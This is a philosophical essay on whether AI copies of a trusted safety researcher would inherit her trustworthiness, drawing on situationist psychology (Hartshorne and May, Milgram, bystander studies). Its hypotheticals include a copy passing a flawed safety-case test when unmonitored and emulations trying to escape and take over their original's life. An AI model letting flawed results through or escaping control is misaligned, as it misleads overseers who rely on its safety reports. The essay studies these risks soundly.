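# Situationist critiques of character and the trustworthiness of AI copies of a particular person

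## Why might a copy of a trustworthy person be expected to be trustworthy?

Situationism is the view that differences in circumstances explain people's behavior better than broad character traits such as honesty or courage. Psychologists and philosophers have mostly debated it as a claim about humans, but it also bears on proposals to make trustworthy AI by copying trustworthy people. These proposals come from several writers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. They reason that if a researcher has been reliable for years, an accurate enough copy of her should be just as reliable, though a situationist can doubt this even if the copy is perfect.

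A copy, in this sense, is any artificial system whose makers intend it to think or act as one particular person would. An *emulation* is a copy that reproduces the workings of the person's brain in software. A laboratory would scan the brain in enough detail to simulate how its cells affect one another, and then run the simulation. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* counts an emulation as successful only if it behaves "truly as a human", even over long timescales. Nobody has made an emulation of a human being. A *trained imitation* is a copy made from records of what the person said and did. A developer trains an AI model on these records, or prompts it with them, so that it produces what the person would probably have produced. Such imitations exist now, though how closely they match their originals is a separate question.

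### Why anyone would copy a safety researcher

The main motive is a shortage of labour. Many people who work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend, expect to hand much of the research to AI. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, doubts that the field is ready to align systems smarter than people. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, he hopes for something easier, a model that is as good at alignment research as human researchers and "that we trust more than ourselves to do this research well". In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, argues that such a system would amount to more human labour, so if human labour could in principle have solved alignment, the system could too, and sooner.

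Someone has to establish from scratch that an ordinary model deserves this trust, but with a copy of a known person, what people already know about that person's trustworthiness seems to be evidence about the copy.

*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a dialogue from November 2023, discusses a plan by the researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad, which he said might produce human emulations before 2040, given unlimited funding. Most of the dialogue concerns feasibility, but the host also explained why emulations would be useful for alignment. Emulated alignment researchers could be run faster, instead of only being made more productive, and a system that originated in a human might come with a better guarantee of alignment than a language model.

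The host then asked whether a large model trained to predict neural activity would work as well. Lisa Thiergart, one of the participants, thought not. An emulation would share the brain's structure as well as its behaviour, and the many living humans would give some indication of how aligned it would be. She worried that a model trained on neural activity might match a person's inputs and outputs but work differently inside, and so behave unpredictably in new situations. Another participant added that a detailed enough scan would let researchers deduce what the brain will do from its parts, whereas a trained model has to extrapolate from examples.

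These are good reasons to expect an emulation to behave like a human being, but weaker reasons to expect it to behave well, because the living humans in Thiergart's comparison have bodies, colleagues and time off, which an emulation may lack. Davidad wrote in the comments that emulations made by any process he knew of would probably be unable to learn or form memories, and that he was no longer pursuing the idea.

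In the 2025 post *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Cole Wyeth offers what he calls an existence proof that a more intelligent agent can share the aims of a less intelligent one. If a person's brain were scanned and the emulation run faster, he argues, the emulation would still care about the original and the projects they had in common. Wyeth confidently holds the weak claim that a typical emulation would care at least a little about its original. He thinks the strong claim, that near-perfect alignment between the two is possible, is approximately true of some people and false of others.

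The post also lists ways the arrangement could go wrong. If the original forced the emulation to work constantly for no reward, the emulation might try to break out and take over the original's life. Someone could drive it insane by running it 10,000 times faster than everything around it. Torture could turn almost any emulation against its original. Even without abuse, an emulation would tend to drift from its original's state of mind, and Wyeth suspects that near-perfect alignment would usually decay into the weak kind. He thinks a basically competent scheme would avoid the worst of these problems. But everything on the list except the drift concerns the emulation's treatment or surroundings, so his proof already depends on decent circumstances. He and a situationist would disagree about how bad circumstances must get before conduct changes.

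A second gap is that caring about one's original is a kind of loyalty, and a laboratory that hands its safety research to a copy needs something other than loyalty from it. One commenter objected that some people are dangerous to others, so a flawless emulation of one of them would be dangerous too. Wyeth replied that he had in mind emulations of many people, and that if some proved evil, the rest would band together and enforce norms, as people do now. In that reply, safety depends much more on the emulations' surroundings than on their characters.

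### What trustworthiness requires

The sociologist Diego Gambetta defined a trustworthy person as one who is likely enough to do something that helps us, or at least does not harm us, whether or not we can monitor her. In *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, the philosopher Karen Jones rejects this account because it counts people as trustworthy whatever their motive, even if it is fear or vanity. She defines a person as trustworthy toward someone in a given domain if she is competent in that domain and would treat the other's counting on her as a compelling reason to act, meaning a reason that can be outweighed, but not easily.

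Fear fails Jones's test because a frightened person has no reason left to deliver when she believes there is no prospect of retaliation. Jones thinks self-interest fails in the same way, and she takes her example from Russell Hardin, who had defended self-interest as the basis of trustworthiness. In *The Brothers Karamazov*, a merchant named Trifonov and an army officer profit together from army funds. Trifonov appears dependable until the officer's posting ends, when he keeps the money he has borrowed and denies that there was ever an arrangement.

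A trustworthy person has the competence and commitment to do what others rely on them to do, even when failure would go unnoticed. Trustworthiness is usually limited to particular matters. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* notes that a surgeon can be extremely trustworthy in the operating theatre and in no other respect. It also reports Katherine Hawley's view that a trustworthy person must not commit to more than she is competent to do. This would matter for a copy that takes on far more work than its original ever handled.

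Christoph Kelp and Mona Simion treat trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations, and they allow that a bad environment can mask the disposition while the person remains trustworthy. On that account, a copy could be trustworthy even on the day it let a flawed result through, so this view could mislead an employer. For a laboratory deciding whether to rely on the copy, the disposition matters only insofar as it leads the copy to fulfil its obligations in the environment where it will work.

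The argument over copies depends on distinguishing two kinds of regularity in people's conduct. *Stability* is behaving the same way over time in similar situations, as when an accountant files honest expense claims every month. *Consistency* is behaving in line with a trait across different kinds of situation, as when the accountant is also honest at cards, with her husband, and in a later job without audits. A *global trait* is a disposition that shows itself consistently across many kinds of situation, while a *local trait* is reliable only within a narrow kind. Ten years of honest expense claims could reflect either a global or a local trait.

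### Researcher R and her copy

Suppose a researcher, R, has worked on AI safety for ten years in an open laboratory. She shares her code and raw data, and colleagues check her work and rerun her experiments. She brings doubtful findings to meetings where others criticize them. She has reported her own mistakes, including embarrassing ones, and nobody has ever caught her hiding one. The laboratory vets her, finds nothing against her and makes a copy of her.

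The copy works alone, too fast for any human colleague to follow, and the laboratory scores it on output. Part of its job is to prepare evidence for safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe enough to use. One day it finds a fault in a test that a new system has already passed. Redoing the test would reduce the copy's output considerably, and nobody will notice if it accepts the result as it stands.

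Relying on the copy could end badly even if it is not malicious, because an ordinary lapse of diligence might be enough. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automating alignment research could produce catastrophically misleading safety cases and convince people that a badly misaligned system is safe, even if the AI agents doing the research are not scheming to sabotage it.

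### The inheritance argument

The case for relying on R's copy can be set out in three premises and a conclusion:

1. R behaved well throughout ten years of vetting.
2. Her conduct shows that she has a lasting trait, namely trustworthiness in safety research.
3. A faithful copy of R has the same traits as R.
4. So the copy will behave well in its new work.

This inheritance argument has force. Employers routinely use people's records to predict their conduct, and it would be odd to treat ten good years as no evidence. The third premise is nearly true by definition, at least for an emulation, because a copy that lacked one of R's traits would not be a faithful copy.

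The word "lasting" is a problem because it can mean stable over time or consistent across different settings. R's record is strong evidence of stability, since she has behaved well year after year in one kind of setting, with colleagues looking on. But the conclusion concerns a different kind of setting, so it requires consistency. If the second premise claims only a local trait, the record supports it, but the conclusion does not follow. A global trait would make the conclusion reasonable, but ten years in one laboratory do not establish that R has one. Situationists doubt that global traits are common, citing experiments in which changes of circumstance altered how people behaved.

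If trustworthiness, properly defined, includes doing the right thing unobserved, as a defender might argue, then the second premise covers the copy's situation, but R's vetting record can't fully support it. The record contains only conduct that somebody observed or later discovered, so it provides almost no evidence of how R acts when a failure would never come to light. Those occasions matter most for the copy.

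Better copying does not help. Let R(*s*) stand for what R would do in situation *s*, and K(*s*) for what her copy would do. Copying is perfect if K(*s*) = R(*s*) for every *s*. The record shows that R(*s*) was good for every situation in some set V, the situations she met during vetting. The laboratory wants to know whether K(*w*) will be good, where *w* is the copy's new work. If the copying is perfect, K(*w*) = R(*w*), so the prediction about the copy is exactly as secure as the same prediction about R. But *w* lies outside V, so the record does not show that R(*w*) would be good. A situationist can therefore grant the third premise in full and still reject the conclusion. If R's carefulness depends on having colleagues around, a perfect copy's carefulness will too.

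None of this shows that the copy will fail, since R may be careful in every setting. But her record alone can't rule out that she is what Jones calls "almost trustworthy" in the new work, responsive to the people who count on her but liable to be swayed by competing considerations.

### Transfer and fidelity

The laboratory needs the answer to two questions to be yes. Would R herself behave well in the copy's circumstances (the *transfer question*)? And would the copy do what R would do in those circumstances (the *fidelity question*)?

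A copy can fail because it differs from the original or because the original would have failed in the same situation. Suppose R would have stopped the flawed result, but an imitation trained mostly on her finished papers has learned how her conclusions read and little of how she reached them. The imitation passes the result because it isn't faithful enough to R. Now suppose R herself would have let the result through when working alone, in a hurry and scored on output. A perfect emulation would do the same in those conditions, and its makers would find no error even if they compared every simulated neuron with the original.

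Writers on imitation have focused mostly on how accurate the imitation would be. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) examine arguments that an advanced learner trained to imitate humans would threaten human extinction, and explain why they think those arguments fail. Their short positive case is that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did, so a learner that took control and let humanity die out would be an extremely poor imitation of any human. Nearly all of their detailed argument defends the claim that the imitation would be accurate.

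The premise about humans has two parts, and the second is stronger. Nobody has gained total control, but this is weak evidence about what people would do with the chance, since nobody has had it. We don't need a record to believe that few people would accept human extinction, because that is such a low standard. R's copy has to meet a much higher standard, which many people who would never harm humanity have fallen short of, for example by letting a doubtful result through late in the day.

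A proposal to copy a named person, made in the comments under *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, also mixes the two questions. The post's author suggested building an AI that simulates Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, doing three months of work. That simulation would create one that simulates six months of his work, and so on up to many decades. Each step would require only a small change, and faithful simulations should watch for errors that build up along the way. Yudkowsky objected on grounds of fidelity, saying he did not think anyone could train an "actress" to simulate him successfully without her becoming dangerous. The author conceded that this might happen by default, and said that preventing it in the early simulations was most of the problem left for humans.

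Solving it would still leave the transfer question open for the last simulations in the chain. The real Yudkowsky has never done decades of work as one of a series of simulations, each vouching for the next, so there is no record of how carefully he would do it.

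## How much do honesty and helpfulness change with circumstances?

Whether R would stay careful in the copy's job depends partly on how much people generally change with their circumstances. Psychologists have studied this since the 1920s, usually by arranging a situation and recording whether people cheated, helped or obeyed. Some of their most famous results have held up badly, but others have lasted, including a few that are closely relevant to a researcher who could hide a mistake.

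### Honesty tests on schoolchildren

In the later 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May ran the Character Education Inquiry at Teachers College, Columbia University, with funding from John D. Rockefeller. Fairchild (2006), whose doctoral thesis deals with the Inquiry's influence on schools, reports that over five years the researchers gave more than 170,000 tests to over 8,000 pupils in public schools and 2,500 in private ones. In the work on deceit, 10,865 pupils spent an average of four hours each on the tests.

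At a conference in 1928, May raised the possibility that conduct is always specific to circumstances. If so, he argued, habits "transfer only to situations that have elements in common". A child who had learned not to cheat in arithmetic might then still steal. Most educators at the time thought of honesty as a trait that a school could build into a child, who would then carry it into the rest of life.

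To find out, he and Hartshorne needed tests that gave a child a chance to deceive without arousing suspicion and showed afterwards exactly what the child had done. In one, pupils took a vocabulary test, and the researchers copied every answer. At a later class, the researchers returned the unmarked papers with an answer key, and the pupils scored their own work while the adult in charge ignored them. If an answer differed from the copy, the pupil had changed it.

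In another test, children had to solve a puzzle with their eyes shut. The odds of succeeding three times in a row without peeping were 1 in 4,096, so a child who did had almost certainly looked. In a third test, each pupil received a box of puzzles containing a dime that seemed to belong to a puzzle the class was not using. The researchers had numbered the boxes by seat, so they knew who kept the money. Altogether, the tests gave children 22 chances to cheat in class, four in athletic contests, two in party games and one in homework. They also included three chances to steal and 46 questions that a child could answer falsely.

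Hartshorne and May had several results for each child, so they could check whether the pupils who changed their answers also took the dime. According to *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (Darley and Batson, 1973), a child's honesty in one situation gave little reason to expect honesty in the next. The children showed little consistency, in the sense introduced earlier. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty and deceit are specific responses to particular situations rather than unified traits.

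That conclusion is stronger than their results support. They also reported that honesty was related to a child's intelligence and home background, and that deceit ran in families. These facts about the child would not have predicted honesty if the situation alone determined it. They accepted that pupils had some consistency of character, which they thought came from experience before the fifth grade, and they claimed to have measured deception only in the types of situation they had studied. A single test is also a crude measure of a child, so measurement error may explain some of the weak correlation between tests.

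Their subjects were also children, with little at stake beyond a test score or a dime. An adult who has spent ten years in a profession that prizes honest data may be more consistent, at least about data. Still, if habits transfer only between situations that share elements, whether R's carefulness carries over depends largely on which elements of her old laboratory it was tied to.

Supervision is one circumstance that may change how honestly people behave. Time magazine reported on tests that May gave to 245 pupils at a public school in Manhattan. When instructors watched so closely that cheating was practically impossible, 3% of the children still cheated. When the instructors left the room or stopped paying attention, the cheaters passed notes. So the good behavior of the other 97% under close watch had not shown which of them would stay honest when unsupervised.

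### Helping strangers

Philosophers who take up situationism have relied much more on experiments about helping. In the most striking of these, in 1972, the psychologists Isen and Levin arranged for some users of a public telephone to find a dime in the coin return slot, while others found nothing. Each person then had a chance to help someone who had dropped papers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016), 88% of those who found a dime helped, compared with 4% of the others. Those percentages correspond to 14 of 16 people and 1 of 25.

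The groups were small, but chance would hardly ever produce a gap that wide. An effect so large should be easy to replicate, yet later researchers have had trouble replicating it. Levin and Isen reported in a 1975 follow-up that people who found a dime were also more likely to mail an apparently lost letter. FORRT, a group that promotes open and reproducible research, records one attempt to repeat that follow-up in its replication atlas. According to FORRT's *Further Studies on the Effect of Feeling Good on Helping*, Weyant and Clark found in 1976 that a dime made no difference to how often people mailed the letter.

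The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions problems replicating the 1972 experiment, but adds that many other studies of mood and helping show a similar pattern. On this evidence, it is reasonable to believe that people in a good mood help somewhat more, but not that finding ten cents can turn a group that almost never helps into one that almost always does.

In their own experiment, Darley and Batson studied the effect of being in a hurry. They recruited students at Princeton Theological Seminary and got usable data from 40 of them. An assistant asked each student to prepare a short talk and then sent him to the next building to record it. Some were to speak about the jobs that suit seminary graduates, and others about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which two religious officials walk past an injured man and a foreigner stops to help him. The assistant told some students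 that they were already late, others that everything was ready for them, and the rest that they had a few minutes to spare.

On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway with his eyes closed, who coughed twice and groaned. The man was part of the experiment but didn't know how much of a hurry each student was in. He scored their responses on a scale from failing to notice him to refusing to leave him.

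Students in a hurry were more likely to walk by. Stanford SPARQ, a university site that summarizes psychological research, reports that 63% of unhurried students stopped. According to the Duke Chronicle (2014), only 16 of all 40 students offered any help, including those who merely told someone about the man afterwards, so the rate among students with less time must have been well below 63%. Students' answers to questionnaires about their religious outlook did not predict who would stop, though they had some bearing on how those who stopped helped.

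Darley and Batson reported that the topic of the talk made no significant difference to whether students helped a man in need, and people often retell the experiment for the irony that students hurrying to preach on the Good Samaritan ignored him. A short blog post, *The Good Samaritan Experiment* (2008), warns readers not to rely on the finding about topic because the data do not seem to support it. A rough calculation gives some reason to agree. If 20 students prepared each talk and about 40% of them helped, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups would be around 30 percentage points either way, so the parable could have made a substantial difference without the experiment detecting it.

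The finding about hurry is safer, since Darley and Batson had predicted it and their data confirmed it more strongly than their other predictions. It still comes from one small experiment run over three days in December 1970. FORRT's *Studies published in the 1970s* lists 64 studies with the recorded replications of each, but it includes neither this experiment nor the 1972 dime experiment. Hurry very probably reduces helping, but the estimate of how much is not very reliable.

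Latané and Rodin's "Lady in Distress" experiment, published in 1969, has held up better. Participants heard a crash and a woman's scream from the next room, as if a bookcase had fallen on her, and then cries of pain. Of those who were alone, 70% did something to help. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, only 7% helped when they were sitting with a stranger who did not react. Later researchers have repeatedly found the same general pattern, the bystander effect, in which each person is less likely to intervene when others are present.

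The strongest evidence that seems to point the other way comes from surveillance footage. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues started with 1,225 clips from Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster in England, and kept the 219 that showed a conflict between at least two people, before police arrived, clearly enough to code what everyone did. They counted anything from a calming gesture to pulling an aggressor away or looking after a victim as an intervention. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of the incidents, and the rate did not differ detectably between the three countries. Earlier estimates from police files ranged from 10.8% to 73.8%, but such files record much less of what bystanders do than video does.

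The 90.9% figure is the share of incidents in which at least one bystander intervened, not the share of bystanders who did. On average, 16.29 bystanders were present and 3.76 intervened, so fewer than one in four people acted. If each of 16 bystanders independently had a 14% chance of intervening, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.86<sup>16</sup>, or about 91%. A victim can therefore be likely to get help even when each bystander is unlikely to intervene. Philpot and colleagues make the same distinction, and they describe the bystander effect as well replicated.

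PsyPost, a website that reports on psychology, lists three weaknesses of the study that the researchers acknowledge: their definition of intervening may be too generous, many of the bystanders may have been drinking, and an observational study cannot establish what caused people to act. The incidents were also public and visible, so they provide little evidence about what a person does when no one else knows that something is wrong.

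The individual rate of helping is the one that matters for R's copy. Her old laboratory may have been reliable partly because many people there could catch an error, just as a crowd is likely to contain somebody who will break up a fight. Copying R does not copy her colleagues. In Latané and Rodin's experiment, however, people helped much more often when alone than in passive company, perhaps because a person who is alone cannot leave the job to anyone else. Being alone might strengthen the copy's sense that the flawed test is its problem, but it also means nobody would notice if the copy did nothing.

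### Orders and roles

Stanley Milgram's experiments applied much more pressure than any of these. In the fifth, a participant questioned a person in another room and, on an authority figure's instructions, gave that person a stronger electric shock for each wrong answer. The shocks were fake, but the participant did not know that. At 270 volts the person was screaming in agony and demanding to be let out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that 80% of participants went at least that far, and that 65% went to the end of the scale, a 450-volt shock they had reason to think was lethal.

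In another version, with the same sort of laboratory and victim, two authorities began to contradict each other when the participant reached 150 volts. Participants stopped there or one step later. This comparison is more informative than the 65% alone because it is evidence against the idea that the people in experiment five were simply cruel or indifferent.

Philosophers still dispute what Milgram's results show about compassion, which the next section discusses. The experiments do show that a direct order can have a very large effect on what ordinary people do, and that one authority's dissent can remove most of that effect. How far this applies to R's copy depends on whether anyone is pressing it to continue. An output target exerts less pressure than a man in the room telling it to go on, but the copy would also have no second authority to disagree with the first.

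People used to cite the Stanford prison experiment alongside Milgram's as proof of how strongly a situation can affect behavior. According to the University of Melbourne's *The infamous Stanford prison experiment was flawed*, the psychologist Philip Zimbardo put 24 young men in a mock prison in a university basement in 1971 and randomly assigned them to be guards or inmates. By the second day the guards were tormenting the inmates, and on the sixth day Zimbardo ended the experiment, which he had planned to run for two weeks. People usually concluded that the role of guard had been enough to make ordinary young men cruel.

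Archival evidence has badly undermined that lesson. For *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment*, Le Texier (2019) examined the surviving records and interviewed 15 participants. Among other problems, he found demand characteristics, which are cues that let participants guess what the experimenters hope to see. Scientific American's *Rethinking the Infamous Stanford Prison Experiment* describes tapes of the people running the prison using psychological tactics to push the guards to be harsh. The most revealing item, according to In-Mind's *Doing ill for ‘the greater good’*, is an 18-minute recording of a meeting between the warden, David Jaffe, and John Mark, a guard who was reluctant to join in.

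*Should Zimbardo's Stanford Prison Experiment be retracted?* appeared as a guest post on the website Retraction Watch after Zimbardo's death in October 2024. Whether or not the study is retracted, it can no longer support the claim that a role by itself changes people. If the guards were cruel because the men in charge urged them on, the study is closer to Milgram's experiments, but it is weaker evidence because Zimbardo had no comparison prison where nobody urged the guards on.

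### Cheating when nobody can check

In the last two decades economists have developed a simpler way to study honesty. A participant rolls a die in private, reports the number, and receives a payment that depends on the report. Participants know that nobody can tell whether any one of them lied, so they have no reason to fear punishment. But a fair die lands on each number equally often, so researchers can estimate how much the group lied from the excess of profitable numbers.

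Economists had long assumed that a person would always lie if the gain outweighed the risk of punishment. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008), who introduced the die version, consider this too pessimistic. They found a robust pattern of lying, but also that participants cared about seeing themselves as honest and not greedy, and tried to disguise their lies, which a person can do by claiming a number just below the most profitable one. They also note that people pay more of their taxes than the risk of audits and penalties alone would predict.

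Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019) combined 90 studies of this type, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On average, people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Suppose participants are paid in dollars the number they report rolling on a die. Honest people earn $3.50 on average and people who always claim a six earn $6, so the possible gain from lying is $2.50. Participants who give up three-quarters of that gain earn about $4.13 on average.

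This average would be the same whether one person in four always claimed a six and the rest were honest, or everyone exaggerated a little, so it doesn't show how many people lied. The pattern of reported numbers helps to distinguish these cases, and the disguised lies that Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi found suggest that some people lie by less than they could. An employer who selects carefully might find people who never cheat in the first case, but there would be none to find in the second.

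Conduct in these games also seems to carry over somewhat to other settings. Abeler and colleagues cite several studies in which people's reports in the game correlated well with cheating outside the laboratory. This counts somewhat against Hartshorne and May's strongest conclusion, because it implies that honesty measured in one setting can predict honesty in another to some degree.

In a much larger field test, researchers handed in more than 17,000 identical wallets at the front desks of hotels, post offices and other public places in 40 countries. Each wallet held a business card, and the amount of cash varied, to test whether staff would contact the owner at the address on the card. Education Week (2023) reports that honesty varied a great deal both within and between countries, but that in general staff were more likely to return a wallet when it held more money. One possible reason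 is that keeping more money feels more like theft, which would fit the concern for self-image in the die experiments.

The wallet research shows that circumstances can also improve conduct, and not always in the direction an incentive would suggest, whereas the helping and obedience studies can leave the impression that circumstances mostly corrupt. Of the research on adults, the die games and the wallet research come closest to the copy's position when it finds the fault in the test, because in both a person can do wrong with little fear of discovery. Most people in them resist most of the temptation. The copy's temptation is different in kind, however, because accepting a finished result requires no lie or theft, only a decision not to look again. It would be easier to do that and still think of oneself as honest.

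### Strong pressures and trivial cues

The findings that have held up best involve circumstances a person could hardly fail to notice, such as an authority giving orders or a companion who ignores a scream. An instructor leaving the room is another such circumstance, although the evidence for its effect is older and thinner. Being in a hurry probably belongs with them. The supposed effect of finding a dime on whether people help is the least trustworthy result.

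Some situationists stress how minor the influences are. The philosophers Maria Merritt, John Doris and Gilbert Harman wrote that the striking thing about the findings is "just how insubstantial the situational influences" behind moral failures seem to be. Their description fits the dime study much better than it fits Milgram's obedience experiments. The influence of a stranger who sits still during an emergency is also less minor than it may look, because his behavior is one of the few clues other people have about whether something is wrong.

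Setting the dime aside still gives little reassurance about R's copy, because its working conditions differ greatly and obviously from her open laboratory. In that respect they resemble the stronger influences more than the trivial ones. The evidence gives reason to expect that such a change could matter, but it doesn't show how much, because nobody in these experiments was an experienced professional doing her own work. The seminarians come closest, since they were men training for a vocation that includes helping people, but they were still students on an errand.

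Most of these experiments are also limited in what they can show about any one person. Hartshorne and May gave many tests to the same children, but Latané and Rodin, Milgram, and Darley and Batson compared different people in different conditions. No participant in the "Lady in Distress" experiment heard the scream once alone and once beside the stranger. Large differences between groups still imply something about individuals. If 70% of people would help when alone and only 7% would help beside a passive stranger, then at least 63% would help in the first situation but not in the second, provided the two groups were alike to begin with.

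No such inference is possible when two groups behave almost identically, because everyone might be steady, or equal numbers might have changed in opposite directions. Even the 63% is only a share of a population and doesn't identify which people belong to it. R might be in that majority, or she might be one of the few who would have gone to the next room whoever was sitting beside her.

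## Do the experiments show that people lack trustworthy characters?

Some philosophers have used experiments on groups to argue that most people would not stay steady under pressure, though these experiments cannot identify who would. In *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics*, Doris (1998) put the conclusion, crudely by his own account, as "people typically lack character". He was arguing against Aristotelian moral philosophers, who think that a good person has firm virtues and acts on them in any situation.

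One of his examples is Jim, the ship's officer in Joseph Conrad's novel *Lord Jim*. People who believe that Jim is courageous expect him to do his duty on a sinking ship, even if they have never seen him on one. In the novel, he fails to do it. A laboratory that relies on R's copy makes the same kind of prediction about the copy's honesty in safety research.

### Doris's three theses and Harman's stronger claim

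Doris attributes three theses to situationism:

1. Differences between situations explain more of the variation in people's behavior than differences between people do.
2. The evidence does not support robust traits, his name for global traits that hold up under pressure.
3. Personalities are usually mixed, so that one person has good dispositions in some situations and bad ones in others.

If the first thesis is true, the safest prediction of what someone will do in a particular situation is usually what most people would do. The first two theses are independent. Almost everybody tries to escape severe pain, so that disposition is robust, but it does not distinguish one person from another. Someone in unusual circumstances may behave quite unlike other people without having any robust trait. R could be such a person if her laboratory was much more open than most.

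Doris takes an extreme case of inconsistency from Robert Jay Lifton's work on Nazi doctors. Before his appointment to Auschwitz, the war criminal Eduard Wirths secretly and illegally treated Jewish patients. Lifton maintains that doctors at Auschwitz could have avoided taking part in atrocities without repercussions, so coercion does not obviously explain the change. Because Wirths had broken the law to help people, anyone vetting him before the war would arguably have had better evidence of good character than the laboratory has about R.

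Doris accepts that people have local traits, which may be very narrow. A person who has just found a dime might reliably help someone who drops papers, but reliably walk on when she hasn't found one. On this view, R may have a real and lasting disposition to be careful, but only in work much like her old work. The best guess about the copy would be that it will do what most competent researchers would do in its job.

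Gilbert Harman went further in 1999 and suggested that there may be no such thing as character. Kupperman (2001) explains in *The Indispensability of Character* that Harman counted only broad dispositions as character traits, so a fear of only roller coasters would be too narrow. Kupperman thinks this overlooks traits of middling breadth. For example, people have long described someone as completely honest about money but less so about sex.

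Later that year Harman claimed that a person with a seemingly ideal moral character will behave much like anyone else in exactly the same situation, apart from random variation. He then allowed that people have different goals and may think they are in different situations. Kupperman objects that this concession undoes the claim, because a very good person differs from most others in just these respects.

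Harman also argued that people commit the fundamental attribution error, which means they explain a person's conduct by her character and overlook her circumstances. Clarke, in *The fundamental attribution error and Harman's case against character traits*, finds good reasons to doubt that the effects seen in experiments pervade ordinary judgments of people. Even if the error is common, it shows only that people ascribe traits too readily, and the traits could still exist. If it is common, that would be a reason to discount the praise of R's colleagues, who may have credited her character for good conduct that was due to the laboratory where she worked. If Harman's strongest claim were true, there would be no moral reason to copy R instead of any other researcher with her skills and goals.

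### Regular conduct in a regular life

Doris argues that friends and colleagues can be predictable even if people lack robust traits, because most people live within a fairly structured range of situations. Their regular conduct may simply reflect their regular lives. Even people who know each other well tend to meet in a few settings and seldom see how the other behaves elsewhere. The regularity they observe could therefore come from either a robust trait or an unchanging situation.

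Only some situations help distinguish between these explanations. In *Character and Consistency*, a chapter of his 2002 book *Lack of Character*, Doris calls a situation diagnostic if it is so unfavorable to a kind of behavior that, when a person behaves that way anyway, her disposition is the best explanation. Being sociable at a party where almost everybody is sociable is weak evidence of an outgoing nature. By the same reasoning, years of good conduct in undemanding situations do not establish virtue.

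Much of R's record looks undemanding in this sense. Because her colleagues checked her work, a mistake she hid would probably have come out anyway, so it was prudent to report it first. An average researcher in that laboratory might have had nearly the same record. The embarrassing mistakes she reported are better evidence of her character, particularly any that nobody else was likely to find.

The records of R's colleagues would help here. If they were all as honest as she was, the laboratory probably explains much of her honesty. If several of them hid mistakes and R did not, something about R made a difference, although it might do so only in a place like that laboratory.

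The laboratory's openness does not show that R lacks robust honesty, since she might have chosen to work there because she is honest.

### Whether the experiments test character

Some critics accept the data but deny that they show much about character. In *Errors about errors*, Sreenivasan (2002) criticizes the experimental situations as tests of a trait because the experimenters ignore how the participant understood the situation, include behavior that has little to do with the trait, and disregard whether a response is the right one, which matters in virtue theory.

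The helping experiments can illustrate all three. A seminarian who thought the slumped man was sleeping off a drink did not knowingly ignore an emergency. Few people would call a shopper callous for walking past a stranger's dropped papers. The number of students who stopped does not show what each should have done, given that someone else was waiting for him.

Experimenters can at least try to correct the first fault. In *A plague on both your houses*, Alfano says that scientists study dispositions by systematically varying whether people are, or think they are, in the conditions that should bring those dispositions out.

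In *Character and Consistency*, Doris answers that psychologists don't need to list every condition in which a trait should show itself, only some that are uncontroversially relevant to it. Seeing someone drop papers hardly meets that standard, but hearing a man scream to be released from electric shocks does, if the participants believed the shocks were real.

Milgram's obedient participants may not have believed they were hurting the victim. D'Cruz (2024), in a review of *Character Trouble*, Doris's 2022 collection of essays, reports findings by Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz about how participants later explained their conduct. In their sample, 72% of those who obeyed mentioned believing that the victim was not being harmed, compared with 11% of those who refused. Doris suspects that the obedient participants were justifying themselves after the fact, and points out that sincere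 disbelief would not explain their extreme stress.

D'Cruz thinks Milgram combined heavy pressure with just enough natural doubt for people to excuse continuing. His reading fits R's copy uncomfortably well, because a copy that finds a fault in a test could easily think of reasons why the fault probably does not matter, some of them plausible.

Sreenivasan also offers limited experimental evidence for character traits. But his main criticism, if it succeeds, only removes an argument against R's having a global trait, without supplying evidence that she has one. The laboratory would still have only her record as evidence, and it would also need to know how R herself would see the copy's situation.

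### Character as a way of reasoning

Kamtekar (2004), in *Situationism and Virtue Ethics on the Content of Our Character*, objects to the conception of character behind the experiments. She argues that situationists look for separate dispositions to behave in stereotyped ways, independent of how people reason, and that these unsurprisingly explain little. In the tradition she defends, character is the whole set of a person's desires, beliefs, goals and values, and a virtuous person uses practical reason to make them support one another.

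Such a person is consistent by her own standards, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, but may look inconsistent to an observer. R might announce one suspicious result to the whole laboratory the same afternoon and keep another to herself for a week while she reruns the experiment. A psychologist who scored her on whether she disclosed results promptly would record one success and one failure, though both times she was trying to avoid misleading people.

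Before Kamtekar wrote, Doris had considered the related view that virtue consists in reliably seeing what matters morally in a situation. He finds it strange to admire someone's unfailing moral perception if she behaves no better than average. He also doubts that the perception is reliable. Darley and Batson thought that hurry had kept some students from realizing that the man in the doorway needed help, so hurry may have changed what they noticed as well as what they did. Doris suspects that reasoning varies with circumstances too. He cites the psychologist Stephen Ceci on how classroom skill at mathematics may carry over poorly to similar calculations at work.

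Kamtekar's reply is still very useful to someone relying on a copy, because reasoning can extend to situations nobody has met before. If R reports mistakes because she understands how a flawed result could mislead people who depend on it, a faithful copy would have the same understanding in its new job. The laboratory could look for signs of this understanding in how she has explained her hardest decisions. It would still need to know whether a copy scored on its output would stop to reason in the same way.

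### Competing virtues

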